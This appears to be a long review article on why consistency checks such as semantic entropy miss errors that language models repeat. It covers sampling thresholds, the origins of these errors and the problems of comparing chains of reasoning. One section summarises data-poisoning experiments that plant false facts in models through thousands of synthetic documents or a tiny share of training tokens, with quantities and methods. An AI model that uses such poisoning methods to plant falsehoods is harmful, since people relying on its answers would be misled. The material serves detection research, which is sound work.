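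These two detectors still measure variation between the same three responses that define the groups, so using them does not fully address the objection. Two other tests address it more directly, but on fewer models. In one, the researchers drew 18 answers per question from LLaDA for 50 questions from each dataset, used nine to assign each error to a group, and gave the detectors only the other nine, repeating this over 50 random splits. The gap remained clear on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but nearly vanished on PopQA, where the gap for the meaning-based detector averaged only 0.02 and was positive in 76% of the splits.

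The strictest test used a classifier that worked from single answers, without comparing samples. The researchers trained it on records of when a diffusion model settled on each word of an answer and how confident the model was at that point. For LLaDA, high-agreement errors were harder to detect on all three datasets. For Dream, they were also harder to detect on all three, but the difference was statistically significant only on PopQA.

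| What the detector measures | Models | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the answers that define the groups | All four | 0.35–0.46 |
| Shared words in the full responses | All four | 0.13–0.29 |
| Distance in meaning between the full responses | All four | 0.08–0.26 |
| Shared words, in separate samples | LLaDA | 0.07–0.31 |
| Distance in meaning, in separate samples | LLaDA | 0.02–0.29 |
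| How one answer takes shape | LLaDA and Dream | 0.04–0.16 |

The definition therefore explains a large part of the raw gap. The remainder suggests that errors a model repeats also resemble right answers in other ways, but the only evidence that doesn't rely on comparing samples comes from diffusion models, which most chatbots don't use. The classifier that used single answers could still detect some high-agreement errors, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79.

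### Three samples or fifteen

High-agreement errors made up 16% to 30% of all errors for Dream, depending on the dataset, and 59% to 77% for the other three models. These shares cannot be compared with the counts by Tan and colleagues, because two matching answers out of three is a much weaker requirement than 15 out of 15.

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability $p$ each time, and its other answers are wrong too, and all different. The chance of getting that answer at least twice in three samples is $3p^2-2p^3$, and the chance of getting it 15 times in a row is $p^{15}$.

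| Chance of the wrong answer on each sample | At least 2 of 3 | All 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 90% | 4% |
| 90% | 97% | 21% |
| 95% | 99% | 46% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A wrong answer that the model gives 80% of the time would nearly always count as a high-agreement error in the three-sample study, but would hardly ever count as a consistent error in the 15-sample one. A semantic entropy check with ten samples would probably flag it. Labels based on three samples are also noisy. When Darshan and colleagues relabelled LLaDA's errors using all 18 answers, about 21% moved to the other group.

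The rule for deciding which answers match also has a large effect. The main analysis counts answers as matching if they share enough words. When the researchers used two-way entailment instead, high-agreement errors made up only 7% to 56% of the total. The order of the models changed on PopQA, contrary to the researchers' claim that it stays the same. LLaDA and Llama 3.1 both had about 65% on PopQA under the word-matching rule, but 20% and 56%, respectively, under entailment.

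Tan and colleagues removed refusals, but Darshan and colleagues did not. In one of Darshan and colleagues' examples of a high-agreement error, Llama replied three times that it could not tell which St George's Cathedral the question meant. That reply would not mislead a user and may have been the best one available. Repeated refusal was the main pattern in at most 2.2% of the LLaDA and Dream errors the researchers compared.

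### Consistent errors in newer models

The largest model in these studies has 72 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two much stronger commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers, from the investment company Vanguard, used 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice questions from two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams and from the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exams. The fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables and has no answer options.

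Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found that 60% of errors (1,213 of 2,014) had a consistency score of at least 0.8. Their study measures a different kind of consistency from the others, as Bahuguna (2026) points out in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. The researchers changed the question itself, rather than only the random seed, in ten ways, including rewording it, shuffling the options, translating it, adding irrelevant text and asking for a different style of reasoning. For each kind of change, they compared the answer to the original question with the answers to three altered versions.

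For multiple-choice questions, the consistency score is 1 minus the ratio of the four answers' entropy to its maximum. If three answers agree and one differs, the score is only 0.59, so reaching 0.8 requires all four to agree. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to the maximum of 1 therefore reduced consistent errors only slightly, from 5.24% to 5.05% of all results.

An error that survives rewording and translation would probably also survive a change of seed. That makes this test harder to pass than ordinary resampling, so 60% might understate the problem. But four answers offer fewer chances for disagreement than 16, which pushes the figure up. The figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the share of errors that semantic entropy would miss.

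The share also differed greatly between the four sets of questions:

| Questions | Errors | Consistent errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

The share was higher on the second level of the CFA exam, which requires more steps of calculation, than on the first. FinQA had the highest share, even though two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance when a model can give any number, possibly because some of the reference answers are wrong. A strong model that answers such a question correctly every time would appear to be making a consistent error. The researchers rely on the professional exams for unambiguous answers, but FinQA is not one of those exams.

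The error counts also overstate the amount of independent evidence. Each result is for one question and one kind of change, so a question that a model always gets wrong can add many errors to the count. The 23,170 results come from only 800 questions, tested with two models and several ways of generating and checking the altered versions.

Even so, consistency was useful in this test, where 8.7% of the answers were wrong. Accepting only answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 would have kept 89.7% of all answers and reduced the error rate to 5.8%. Among the rejected answers, 34% were wrong. The improvement is worthwhile for a system that can send one answer in ten to a person for review, but it is a poor basis for treating the accepted answers as verified, because they still contain most of the errors.

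Results on other tests of strong models are mixed. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes leading models' errors on the US law school admission test as deterministic, typically the same in five samples out of five, but its figures for GPT-5 are less discouraging. The model's first answer was right on 97.3% of 1,037 questions, which leaves about 28 errors. A majority vote over five samples corrected 18 of them and introduced no new ones. On those 18 questions, the first answer differed from the majority, so a consistency check could have detected the disagreement.

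Reasoning may matter as well as size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that a model's wrong answers were more likely to match each other when its reasoning mode was on.

The share of consistent errors varies widely with the model and the questions, so Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring it on a small labelled sample before relying on a consistency check in a new field. If the model is accurate, the sample cannot be very small, because it would contain too few errors. At an error rate of 8.7%, 500 labelled questions would contain about 43 errors. If 60% of those were consistent, the margin of error on that share would be about plus or minus 15 percentage points.

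## Where consistent errors come from

Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors but did not establish their causes. They suggest that models may pick up common misconceptions from their training data, or acquire biases when developers later train them on example answers, and they call for controlled experiments. The cause affects which detector will work. If most of the web repeats a falsehood, a second model has probably learned it too, so asking that model will not help. If the error depends on how the user phrased the prompt, rephrasing it may be enough to expose the error.

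### False statements in the training data

A language model learns to predict text that people have written, so when people often write something false, a model that predicts their writing well will repeat it. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the text the model learned from. For example, GPT-3 produced the answer that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

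The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the 817 questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording. Both results make sense if larger models had learned the myths more thoroughly. Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the 58% is a poor estimate of the model's truthfulness on questions in general.

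Models have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before training on human feedback, and much better afterwards. Such training can therefore teach a model not to repeat a myth it has learned. Ganesh and colleagues found that the remaining errors tend to be stable when the prompt is varied.

To prove that false text causes such errors, researchers have to add the false text themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, training most of them into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one fact at a time. The facts ranged from plausible, such as a false report about a golfer's career, to absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles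 and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and continued training the target model on the mixture.

The model then applied the false facts in tasks that did not mention them. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The researchers also told models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, which reduced the false answers only slightly. The models also kept most of the false facts through four rounds of argument with a second model. Absurd facts were applied less consistently. For example, the model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text.

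False statements that a model only reads in its prompt are less persistent. Slocum and colleagues found that models often gave up such statements when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even models trained to accept facts from their prompts abandoned them when challenged repeatedly.

### How much false text it takes

Slocum and colleagues compared training sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 false documents. Models usually learned the false fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and absurd facts required more. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions made no clear difference, but training worked better when the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. Popular myths have both properties, since people repeat them in much the same form.

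In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false single-sentence texts, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained matching models on true sentences, so that any difference had to come from the false content. With 500 false sentences per country, two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000 per country, eight models from several families preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time on average, across five ways of phrasing the statement.

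Tian and Rizoiu also tested the models with indirect questions. Each model played a guessing game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then used the answers to choose among eight cities. Qwen3.5-9B-Base preferred the false capital 99.6% of the time when questioned directly, but its answers led to the false capital in only 2.7% of games, compared with 0.3% for the model trained on true sentences. Part of the difference arises because the rule can correct a single wrong answer. But even on individual questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answers matched the false one only 42% of the time. A model can therefore give the same false answer to every direct question and still contain enough information to contradict it.

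Real misinformation had a less uniform effect. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. In three separate runs, Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included the posts, which made up 1.76% of it, and then gave the model 12 open-ended prompts about the fires. The false claim about arrests appeared in 15 of the 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The 15 answers were unevenly spread across the runs, which ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12.

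A small amount of false training text can affect what a model says across a whole subject, such as medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation and found that models trained on this data produced more harmful medical statements. The models still did as well as unaltered ones on standard medical benchmarks. However, a rise in harmful statements doesn't show whether a model gives the same false answer each time it is asked a question.

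*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that could write coherent justifications of a planted falsehood early in the poisoning. With further exposure, they still produced the falsehood, but their writing became repetitive and lost its logical structure. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could plant false text in training data by posting on public discussion pages.

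### Did the planted falsehoods become consistent errors?

These experiments show that false documents can cause false answers that persist across phrasings. They come close to showing that false documents cause consistent errors, but their main results do not measure consistency directly. Slocum and colleagues report the share of responses that fit the false fact, averaged over many questions. Tian and Rizoiu's direct test compares the probabilities of two named answers without sampling any.

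Models with the same average error rate can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are false. The model might give the same false answer every time on 95% of the questions and never on the rest, in which case ten samples would agree on every question. Or it might give the false answer 95% of the time on each question. Ten samples would then all agree on only about 60% of the questions, and a consistency check could detect the error on the other 40%.

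Still, the planted facts suggest one reason consistent errors are hard to detect by other means. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on any subject. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events. The probes could not distinguish these falsehoods from other facts the model had learned, which may partly explain why the probes of Tan and colleagues did worse on consistent errors.

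The planted facts also differ from ordinary misconceptions in how the model learns them. Slocum and colleagues trained a finished model on thousands of documents about one false claim in a single burst. During normal training, a myth is scattered among billions of other documents, many of which contradict it. The experiments show that training on false text is enough to cause consistent errors, but not what share of ordinary consistent errors it explains.

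### A guess that comes out the same each time

Darshan and colleagues give the example of a model that three times described the footballer Masahito Noto as a baseball player. Probably few websites make this mistake. A simpler explanation is that the model had no information about Noto and inferred his sport from his name. Baseball is very popular in Japan, so text that mentions a Japanese athlete is often about baseball.

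Darshan and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, and they warn that their groups of errors do not imply different underlying mechanisms. One test would be to ask the same model which sport several invented Japanese athletes play. If it kept answering baseball, the name alone would be enough to produce the error.

The kind of question probably matters too. There are only a few popular sports, so one of them can easily dominate the sampled answers. Another question in the same study asked who composed *The Mission*, and the three sampled answers were all wrong and all different: "various", James Horner and the Doors. No single composer is as obvious a guess as baseball is for a sport.

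A low sampling temperature can make an uncertain guess look consistent. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, either baseball, with a probability of 0.8, or football, with a probability of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it would answer baseball 15 times in a row only 3.5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which Tan and colleagues used to define consistent errors, the probability of baseball rises to 0.94, and the model would give 15 identical answers about 40% of the time. Some of the consistent errors they counted could therefore be moderately confident guesses.

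*HACK* has a category, "uninformed guesses", for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty but without knowing the right one. It says these might come from either memorized falsehoods or plausible invention, but its method does not separate the two.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Some errors are harder to explain by missing knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one at temperature 0 and five at 0.5. They then asked these questions in two new settings. In one, the user sounded like a child who needed help with a school project. In the other, a student was taking a hard test that he only needed to pass, and the prompt contained deliberate spelling mistakes. They counted a wrong answer at temperature 0 in these settings as an error despite knowledge.

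Next they measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer, using the probability of its first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, giving both equal weight. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 10% to 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

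That range is not a count of consistent errors, because the probability threshold can admit answers that a model would rarely repeat every time. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the best threshold on first-token probability was 0.5, and a model would give an answer of that probability ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Some of the answers marked wrong may also be correct. In one of the six printed examples, a model was asked for the measure of the number of species in an area and gave the correct term, "species richness", but the dataset's answer was "biodiversity". In another, a model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the role in the 2018 remake, but the dataset's answer was June Lockhart, from the original series.

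Another objection is that certainty scores are noisy, so a few errors will land above any threshold by luck. If luck explained all the high-certainty errors, different questions should have them in each setting. To test this, Simhi and colleagues calculated what percentage of the questions with high-certainty errors in either setting had them in both. They compared this percentage with those from 10,000 random selections of the same number of errors. In an appendix, they made the same calculation for the errors with the lowest certainty. The table gives the results on TriviaQA, using first-token probability.

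| Model | Random errors | Least certain errors | Most certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 18% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 8% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 8% | 19% | 36% |

High-certainty errors recurred far more often than random ones, so chance does not explain them. But the least certain errors also recurred. Much of the overlap therefore arises because a question tends to receive a similar certainty score in both settings, whether high or low. For the base versions, the most certain errors recurred only slightly more than the least certain ones. The evidence for a distinct group of confident errors is stronger for the Instruct versions.

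Spelling mistakes and a low pass mark in a prompt might themselves invite bad answers. In *HACK*, Simhi and several of the same colleagues repeated the work with prompts that human annotators confirmed were neutral. The models still gave wrong answers to 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions they knew, and to 7% to 11% of those from Natural Questions, which is based on real Google searches. Of these errors, 9% to 43% were high-certainty. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for answers that were "truthful and meticulously accurate".

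*HACK* also tests whether the model has the knowledge when it answers incorrectly. The researchers used a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations on right and wrong answers, then added that difference to its activations while it was answering. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should mainly help when the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the TriviaQA errors made despite knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups, although most errors in both remained.

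With these errors, the samples may all agree on the right answer under one prompt and all agree on a wrong answer under another. A consistency check that changes only the random seed would not reveal this conflict, but one that changes the prompt might.

However, errors that a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge are probably a minority of all errors. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B never answered 7,356 questions correctly. It always answered 15,829 correctly, but the neutral prompts caused errors on about 5% of those, or roughly 825. Errors without the knowledge therefore outnumbered errors despite it by about nine to one. On Natural Questions, the ratio was about twenty to one. Unless errors without the knowledge are rarely consistent, they must account for most consistent errors.

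### Training that rewards a confident answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers train models to guess rather than answer "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so a model trained to score well will always guess.

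They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. Guessing then pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

which simplifies to p > t. With t set at 0.75, a mistake costs three points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average, so the model would do better to decline.

This argument explains why models guess, but not why they would make the same guess each time. The example Kalai and colleagues give is an inconsistent error. They asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different wrong dates.

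Training that rewards only correct answers should push a model towards repeating its most probable answer. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.5, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.2, and these match the real chances of each being right. If it draws its answer in those proportions, it will be right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If it always gives its most probable answer, it will be right 50% of the time. On questions where the most probable answer is wrong, such training would turn inconsistent errors into consistent ones. This is an inference from the scoring rule, and actual training may work differently.

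Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, makes models more confident in their errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* examined errors that models made despite knowing the correct answer. For the base Mistral model, about 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the Instruct version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Liu's results for Qwen3-14B also fit this pattern, though the effect differed between models.

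*HACK* set a separate certainty threshold for each model, and its results depend on how certainty is measured. With semantic entropy, the Instruct version of Mistral had a larger share of high-certainty errors than the base version, at 23% versus 11% on TriviaQA and 31% versus 20% on Natural Questions. With first-token probability, the Instruct version had a smaller share on Natural Questions, at 29% versus 40%.

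Instruction tuning changes the reward for guessing, but it also changes the format and length of the answers and the examples the model learns from. A comparison between a base model and its Instruct version can't show which of these changes made the model more certain when it is wrong. To isolate the effect that Kalai and colleagues describe, someone would have to train two copies of a model the same way, except that only one is penalized for mistakes.

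### Do different models repeat the same errors?

Language models learn from much of the same public web, so if widely repeated falsehoods caused most consistent errors, different models should often make the same errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

The 9.6% figure counts against a strong version of the shared-data explanation, but it may be low for other reasons. Llama 3.1 70B has five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-14B, so it may know more of the answers, and the strict definition of a consistent error makes a match less likely. The figure could also still be well above chance. If Llama made consistent errors on 3% of all questions, for example, its rate on the questions Qwen consistently got wrong would be more than three times as high.

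Darshan and colleagues provide enough detail to calculate how often wrong answers would match by chance. LLaDA and Dream, the two diffusion models, both failed on the same 347 questions. The table shows how many of these were high-agreement errors, meaning at least two of a model's three wrong answers matched.

| | Dream: high agreement | Dream: low agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA: high agreement | 67 | 181 | 248 |
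| LLaDA: low agreement | 17 | 82 | 99 |
| Total | 84 | 263 | 347 |

If the two models' patterns were unrelated, about 60 questions (248 × 84 ÷ 347) would have been high-agreement errors for both. The actual number was 67, and chance could explain the difference. Even on those 67 questions, the two models may have repeated different wrong answers. However, labels based on three samples are noisy, and the noise would hide part of any real connection.

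In *HACK*, the errors that models make despite knowing the answer overlap between models a little more than chance predicts. Of the questions that two models both knew and at least one got wrong, 9% to 16% were answered wrong by both. Independent errors at the study's error rates would overlap on about 2% to 7%. Some questions seem to be hard for more than one model, but most of these errors occur in only one.

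Because the overlap is low, shared web myths probably do not explain most consistent errors on ordinary factual questions. TruthfulQA may be different, since Lin and colleagues wrote its questions around such myths. Training data could still be a cause. Companies collect and filter their data differently, and models learned a planted fact only after thousands of documents, so two models could be trained on the same falsehood and only one of them learn it. The low overlap does not favour the guessing hypothesis either. The link between Japanese athletes and baseball should be in every model's training data, so guesses of that kind should also overlap.

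Researchers could run the controlled experiment that Tan and colleagues ask for by slightly extending the work of Slocum and colleagues. They could train copies of a model on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 false documents, sample 15 answers to each question, and count how often all 15 repeat the falsehood. They could also ask the same questions about invented people and places to measure how often a model repeats an answer it could not have learned in training.

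## What to compare when the answer is a chain of reasoning

Most of the errors described so far were about single facts, such as which sport a footballer plays. A program can compare ten short answers because each makes one claim. A worked solution to a maths problem makes many claims, and most of them depend on earlier ones. Comparing the full text may show little agreement even between correct solutions, since they may share hardly any sentences. Comparing only the final number may hide errors, because faulty solutions can reach the same one. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to compare the whole text, the separate steps or only the final answer.

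The original tests of semantic entropy offer little guidance on how well the method handles long solutions. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as "most natural for sentences that express a single proposition". SVAMP, a set of elementary-school word problems, was the only maths dataset among their five. Their prompt asked for each answer in one brief sentence, so the models had no room to write out a long solution.

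### One wrong step

Suppose a problem asks how long a pump takes to fill a cone-shaped tank that is 6 metres across at the top and 5 metres deep. The pump delivers 0.5 cubic metres a minute. A model writes:

1. The radius is half of 6 metres, which is 3 metres.
2. The pump delivers 30 cubic metres an hour.
3. The volume of the tank is π × 3² × 5, or about 141.4 cubic metres.
4. Dividing 141.4 by 30 gives 4.71 hours.
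5. The tank takes about 4 hours 43 minutes to fill.

Step 3 uses the formula for a cylinder, but a cone holds a third as much, so the right answer is about 1 hour 34 minutes. Every other step is correct, given the ones before it. Suppose the model makes this mistake in 8 of 10 solutions and solves the problem correctly in the other 2.

Comparing the whole text would be almost useless. One solution might begin with a unit conversion, another might include an explanation of the formula, and a third might include an arithmetic check. If each has a detail that the others lack, no two solutions entail each other. The program would then put all ten in separate groups and return 2.30 nats, the highest possible score for ten samples, even if all ten solutions were correct.

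Comparing the final answers gives two groups, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2:

$$SE=-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 0.50$$

This score is fairly low, less than half that of the earlier five-three-two split between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. A check that flags any disagreement would catch the error, but one that flags only the most varied answers might miss it.

Comparing separate steps could also mislead in another way. Suppose the program keeps the first three steps and resamples the rest. Nearly all the new versions will agree, because dividing 141.4 by 30 is easy. Steps 4 and 5 would look reliable, and their arithmetic is, but the conclusion is still wrong because of the mistake in step 3. Only resampling step 3 could expose that mistake, and the program can't identify that step in advance.

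### Checking claims one at a time

Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to longer text. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had no extensive biographies online. A program extracted 150 factual claims from the text, and the researchers labelled each one true or false by hand.

The simplest approach would have been to regenerate each sentence several times and compare the versions. But one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The sentences would then differ in meaning without contradicting each other. To avoid this, the program works backwards from each claim:

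1. A language model writes questions that the claim would answer. For a claim that someone was born in Leeds, one question might be "Where was she born?"
2. GPT-4 answers each question three times.
3. The program groups the three new answers and the original claim by meaning, and calculates their discrete semantic entropy.
4. It averages the entropy over all the questions for that claim.

With four answers, the score is 0 if they all agree, 0.56 nats if three agree and one differs, and 1.39 nats if all four differ. The method ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the most doubtful 20% of claims had been removed.

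The procedure suits biographies because most of the facts in them are independent of one another. If the birthplace is wrong, the claim about the person's university may still be right, and a question about either makes sense without the other. In a solution, later steps depend on earlier ones. To check step 4, the program could ask how long it takes to pump 141.4 cubic metres at 30 cubic metres an hour. The model would answer 4.71 hours every time, because the question already contains the error. If the program instead asked how long the tank takes to fill, without giving the volume, the model would have to solve the whole problem again, and the check would only compare final answers.

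Step 3 is easier to isolate because the program can prompt the model for the volume of a cone with those measurements. But if the model uses the cylinder formula 80% of the time, all three new answers will repeat the mistake in about 51% of cases (0.8³), giving a score of zero.

The model might answer a question better in isolation than in the middle of a solution. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* found that changing the prompt can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right, and a long chain of reasoning also changes the context. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes "context-sensitive factual hallucinations" as very common among the errors of reasoning models. For these errors, asking about each claim separately could expose a contradiction that resampling the rest of the chain would not, though checking every step takes many more samples.

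### Comparing the reasoning of reasoning models

Reasoning models often try ideas and then abandon them in their chains of thought, which makes two chains even harder to compare. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of comparing chains on six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained to imitate it. They used four sets of factual questions and compared a main answer to each question with five more sampled at temperature 1. A separate model graded the main answer against a reference.

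In one example, three of a model's four answers mentioned New York City, but the chains of reasoning reached it in different ways, often through unsupported claims. Comparing only the final answers would have shown near agreement.

The researchers first compared the raw reasoning. They split the main chain into paragraphs and used an entailment model to estimate how likely each paragraph was to contradict the other chains. This method did much worse than comparing final answers with SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by the similarity of numerical representations of their meaning. Adding the raw comparison to SINdex made the results worse on average.

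They then trained a small model to shorten each chain. It receives the question, the full reasoning and the final answer, and writes only the steps needed to reach that answer, usually in 85 to 100 tokens. Their full method, RACE, adds together four scores:

- how far the shortened main chain contradicts the shortened versions of the others
- how much the final answers vary, measured by SINdex
- how poorly the main chain's shortened reasoning predicts the other samples' answers
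- what share of the names and other entities in the main chain's full reasoning is missing from its shortened version

The table averages their results over the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

| What the program compares | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | 0.60 | 0.49–0.71 |
| Final answers (SINdex) | 0.76 | 0.65–0.89 |
| Final answers and raw reasoning | 0.73 | 0.57–0.88 |
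| Final answers and shortened reasoning (RACE) | 0.80 | 0.72–0.91 |

Shortening the reasoning made a large difference. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, comparing raw reasoning gave an average AUROC of 0.62 across five of the models. Comparing shortened reasoning gave 0.77, slightly above the 0.76 for final answers alone, and the full method gave 0.79.

Part of this success may come from the final answers rather than the reasoning. The model that shortens a chain is given the chain's final answer and selects steps that lead to it, so chains with different answers will tend to produce contradictory steps. The small gain from combining the scores suggests that the reasoning adds some information. The test also graded only the final answers, so it shows that comparing the reasoning helps to find wrong answers but doesn't show whether it can find bad reasoning behind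 right ones. The questions were factual, so the results may not apply to long mathematical solutions.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.59 on the five reasoning models for which the researchers could calculate it, compared with 0.75 on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary model answering directly. SINdex, which also compares only final answers, scored 0.76 on the same five reasoning models. The variation among final answers was therefore helpful for detecting hallucinations, but semantic entropy, as set up here, mostly failed to measure it. The gap could be due to how the two methods group answers or to semantic entropy's use of the model's token probabilities.

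### Does step-by-step reasoning hide errors?

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step often makes its answers more accurate, but it may also make the remaining errors harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, asked a model when the Earth is closest to the Sun. It wrongly answered that this happens during the summer, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. A detector gave the answer a high hallucination score without the reasoning, but only an average score with it.

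In a first experiment, the researchers used the probabilities of multiple-choice answers to separate right answers from wrong ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions, step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.77. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, accuracy similarly rose from 67% to 88% while the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

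The AUROC could be lower here even if the prompt made no particular error harder to detect. Llama's errors fell from about 111 to 27. If the prompt mainly corrected the answers the model was least certain about, the remaining errors would be the harder ones to detect, as in the earlier example of a better model that mostly makes consistent errors. In the Earth and Sun example, the score did change on an error the model made under both prompts, but a fair test would need to compare many such errors.

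The main experiment tested eight detectors on four models and four datasets, with three styles of step-by-step prompt and two ways of grading the answers. The AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. This is a modest tendency, since half would fall if the prompts made no difference on average, and the count does not show how large the declines were.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that consistency checks held up better than methods that rely on the model's judgement of its own answers. In one example, a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film. With a step-by-step prompt, it claimed to rely on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Resampling still produced the correct title, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 samples for one consistency check and 1 of 20 for another.

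In the full results, consistency checks as a group were not clearly the most robust, although some of them did well. Each detector had 96 combinations. EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal activations vary between samples, got worse in 48 of them. SelfCheckGPT got worse in 56 when an entailment model compared the samples, but in 68 when a language model judged whether they supported the answer. The language-model version was the best in the original SelfCheckGPT study. A score based on the model's attention, which does not involve resampling, got worse in only 41.

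### Watching the answer settle

A program can pause a single solution after each step and measure how uncertain the final answer still is, instead of comparing finished solutions. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one solution to each problem. After every step, the program sampled five short completions, extracted their final answers and calculated the entropy of those answers. It checked whether the entropy rose by more than 0.01 nats between any two consecutive steps.

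In a first test on 300 problems from GSM8K, the entropy never rose in 221 solutions. Of these, 68.8% were correct, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total fall in entropy between the first step and the last did not predict correctness. On the full GSM8K test set and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, accuracy dropped with each additional rise:

| Times the entropy rose | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on MATH-500 |
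|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| Once | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| Twice | 72.3% | 24.2% |

The pattern also appeared with a Mistral model, for which 72.3% of the solutions with no rise were correct, compared with 37.6% of the rest. Checking one main solution for rises therefore gives useful information about whether it is correct, and the rises may suggest where the reasoning went wrong.

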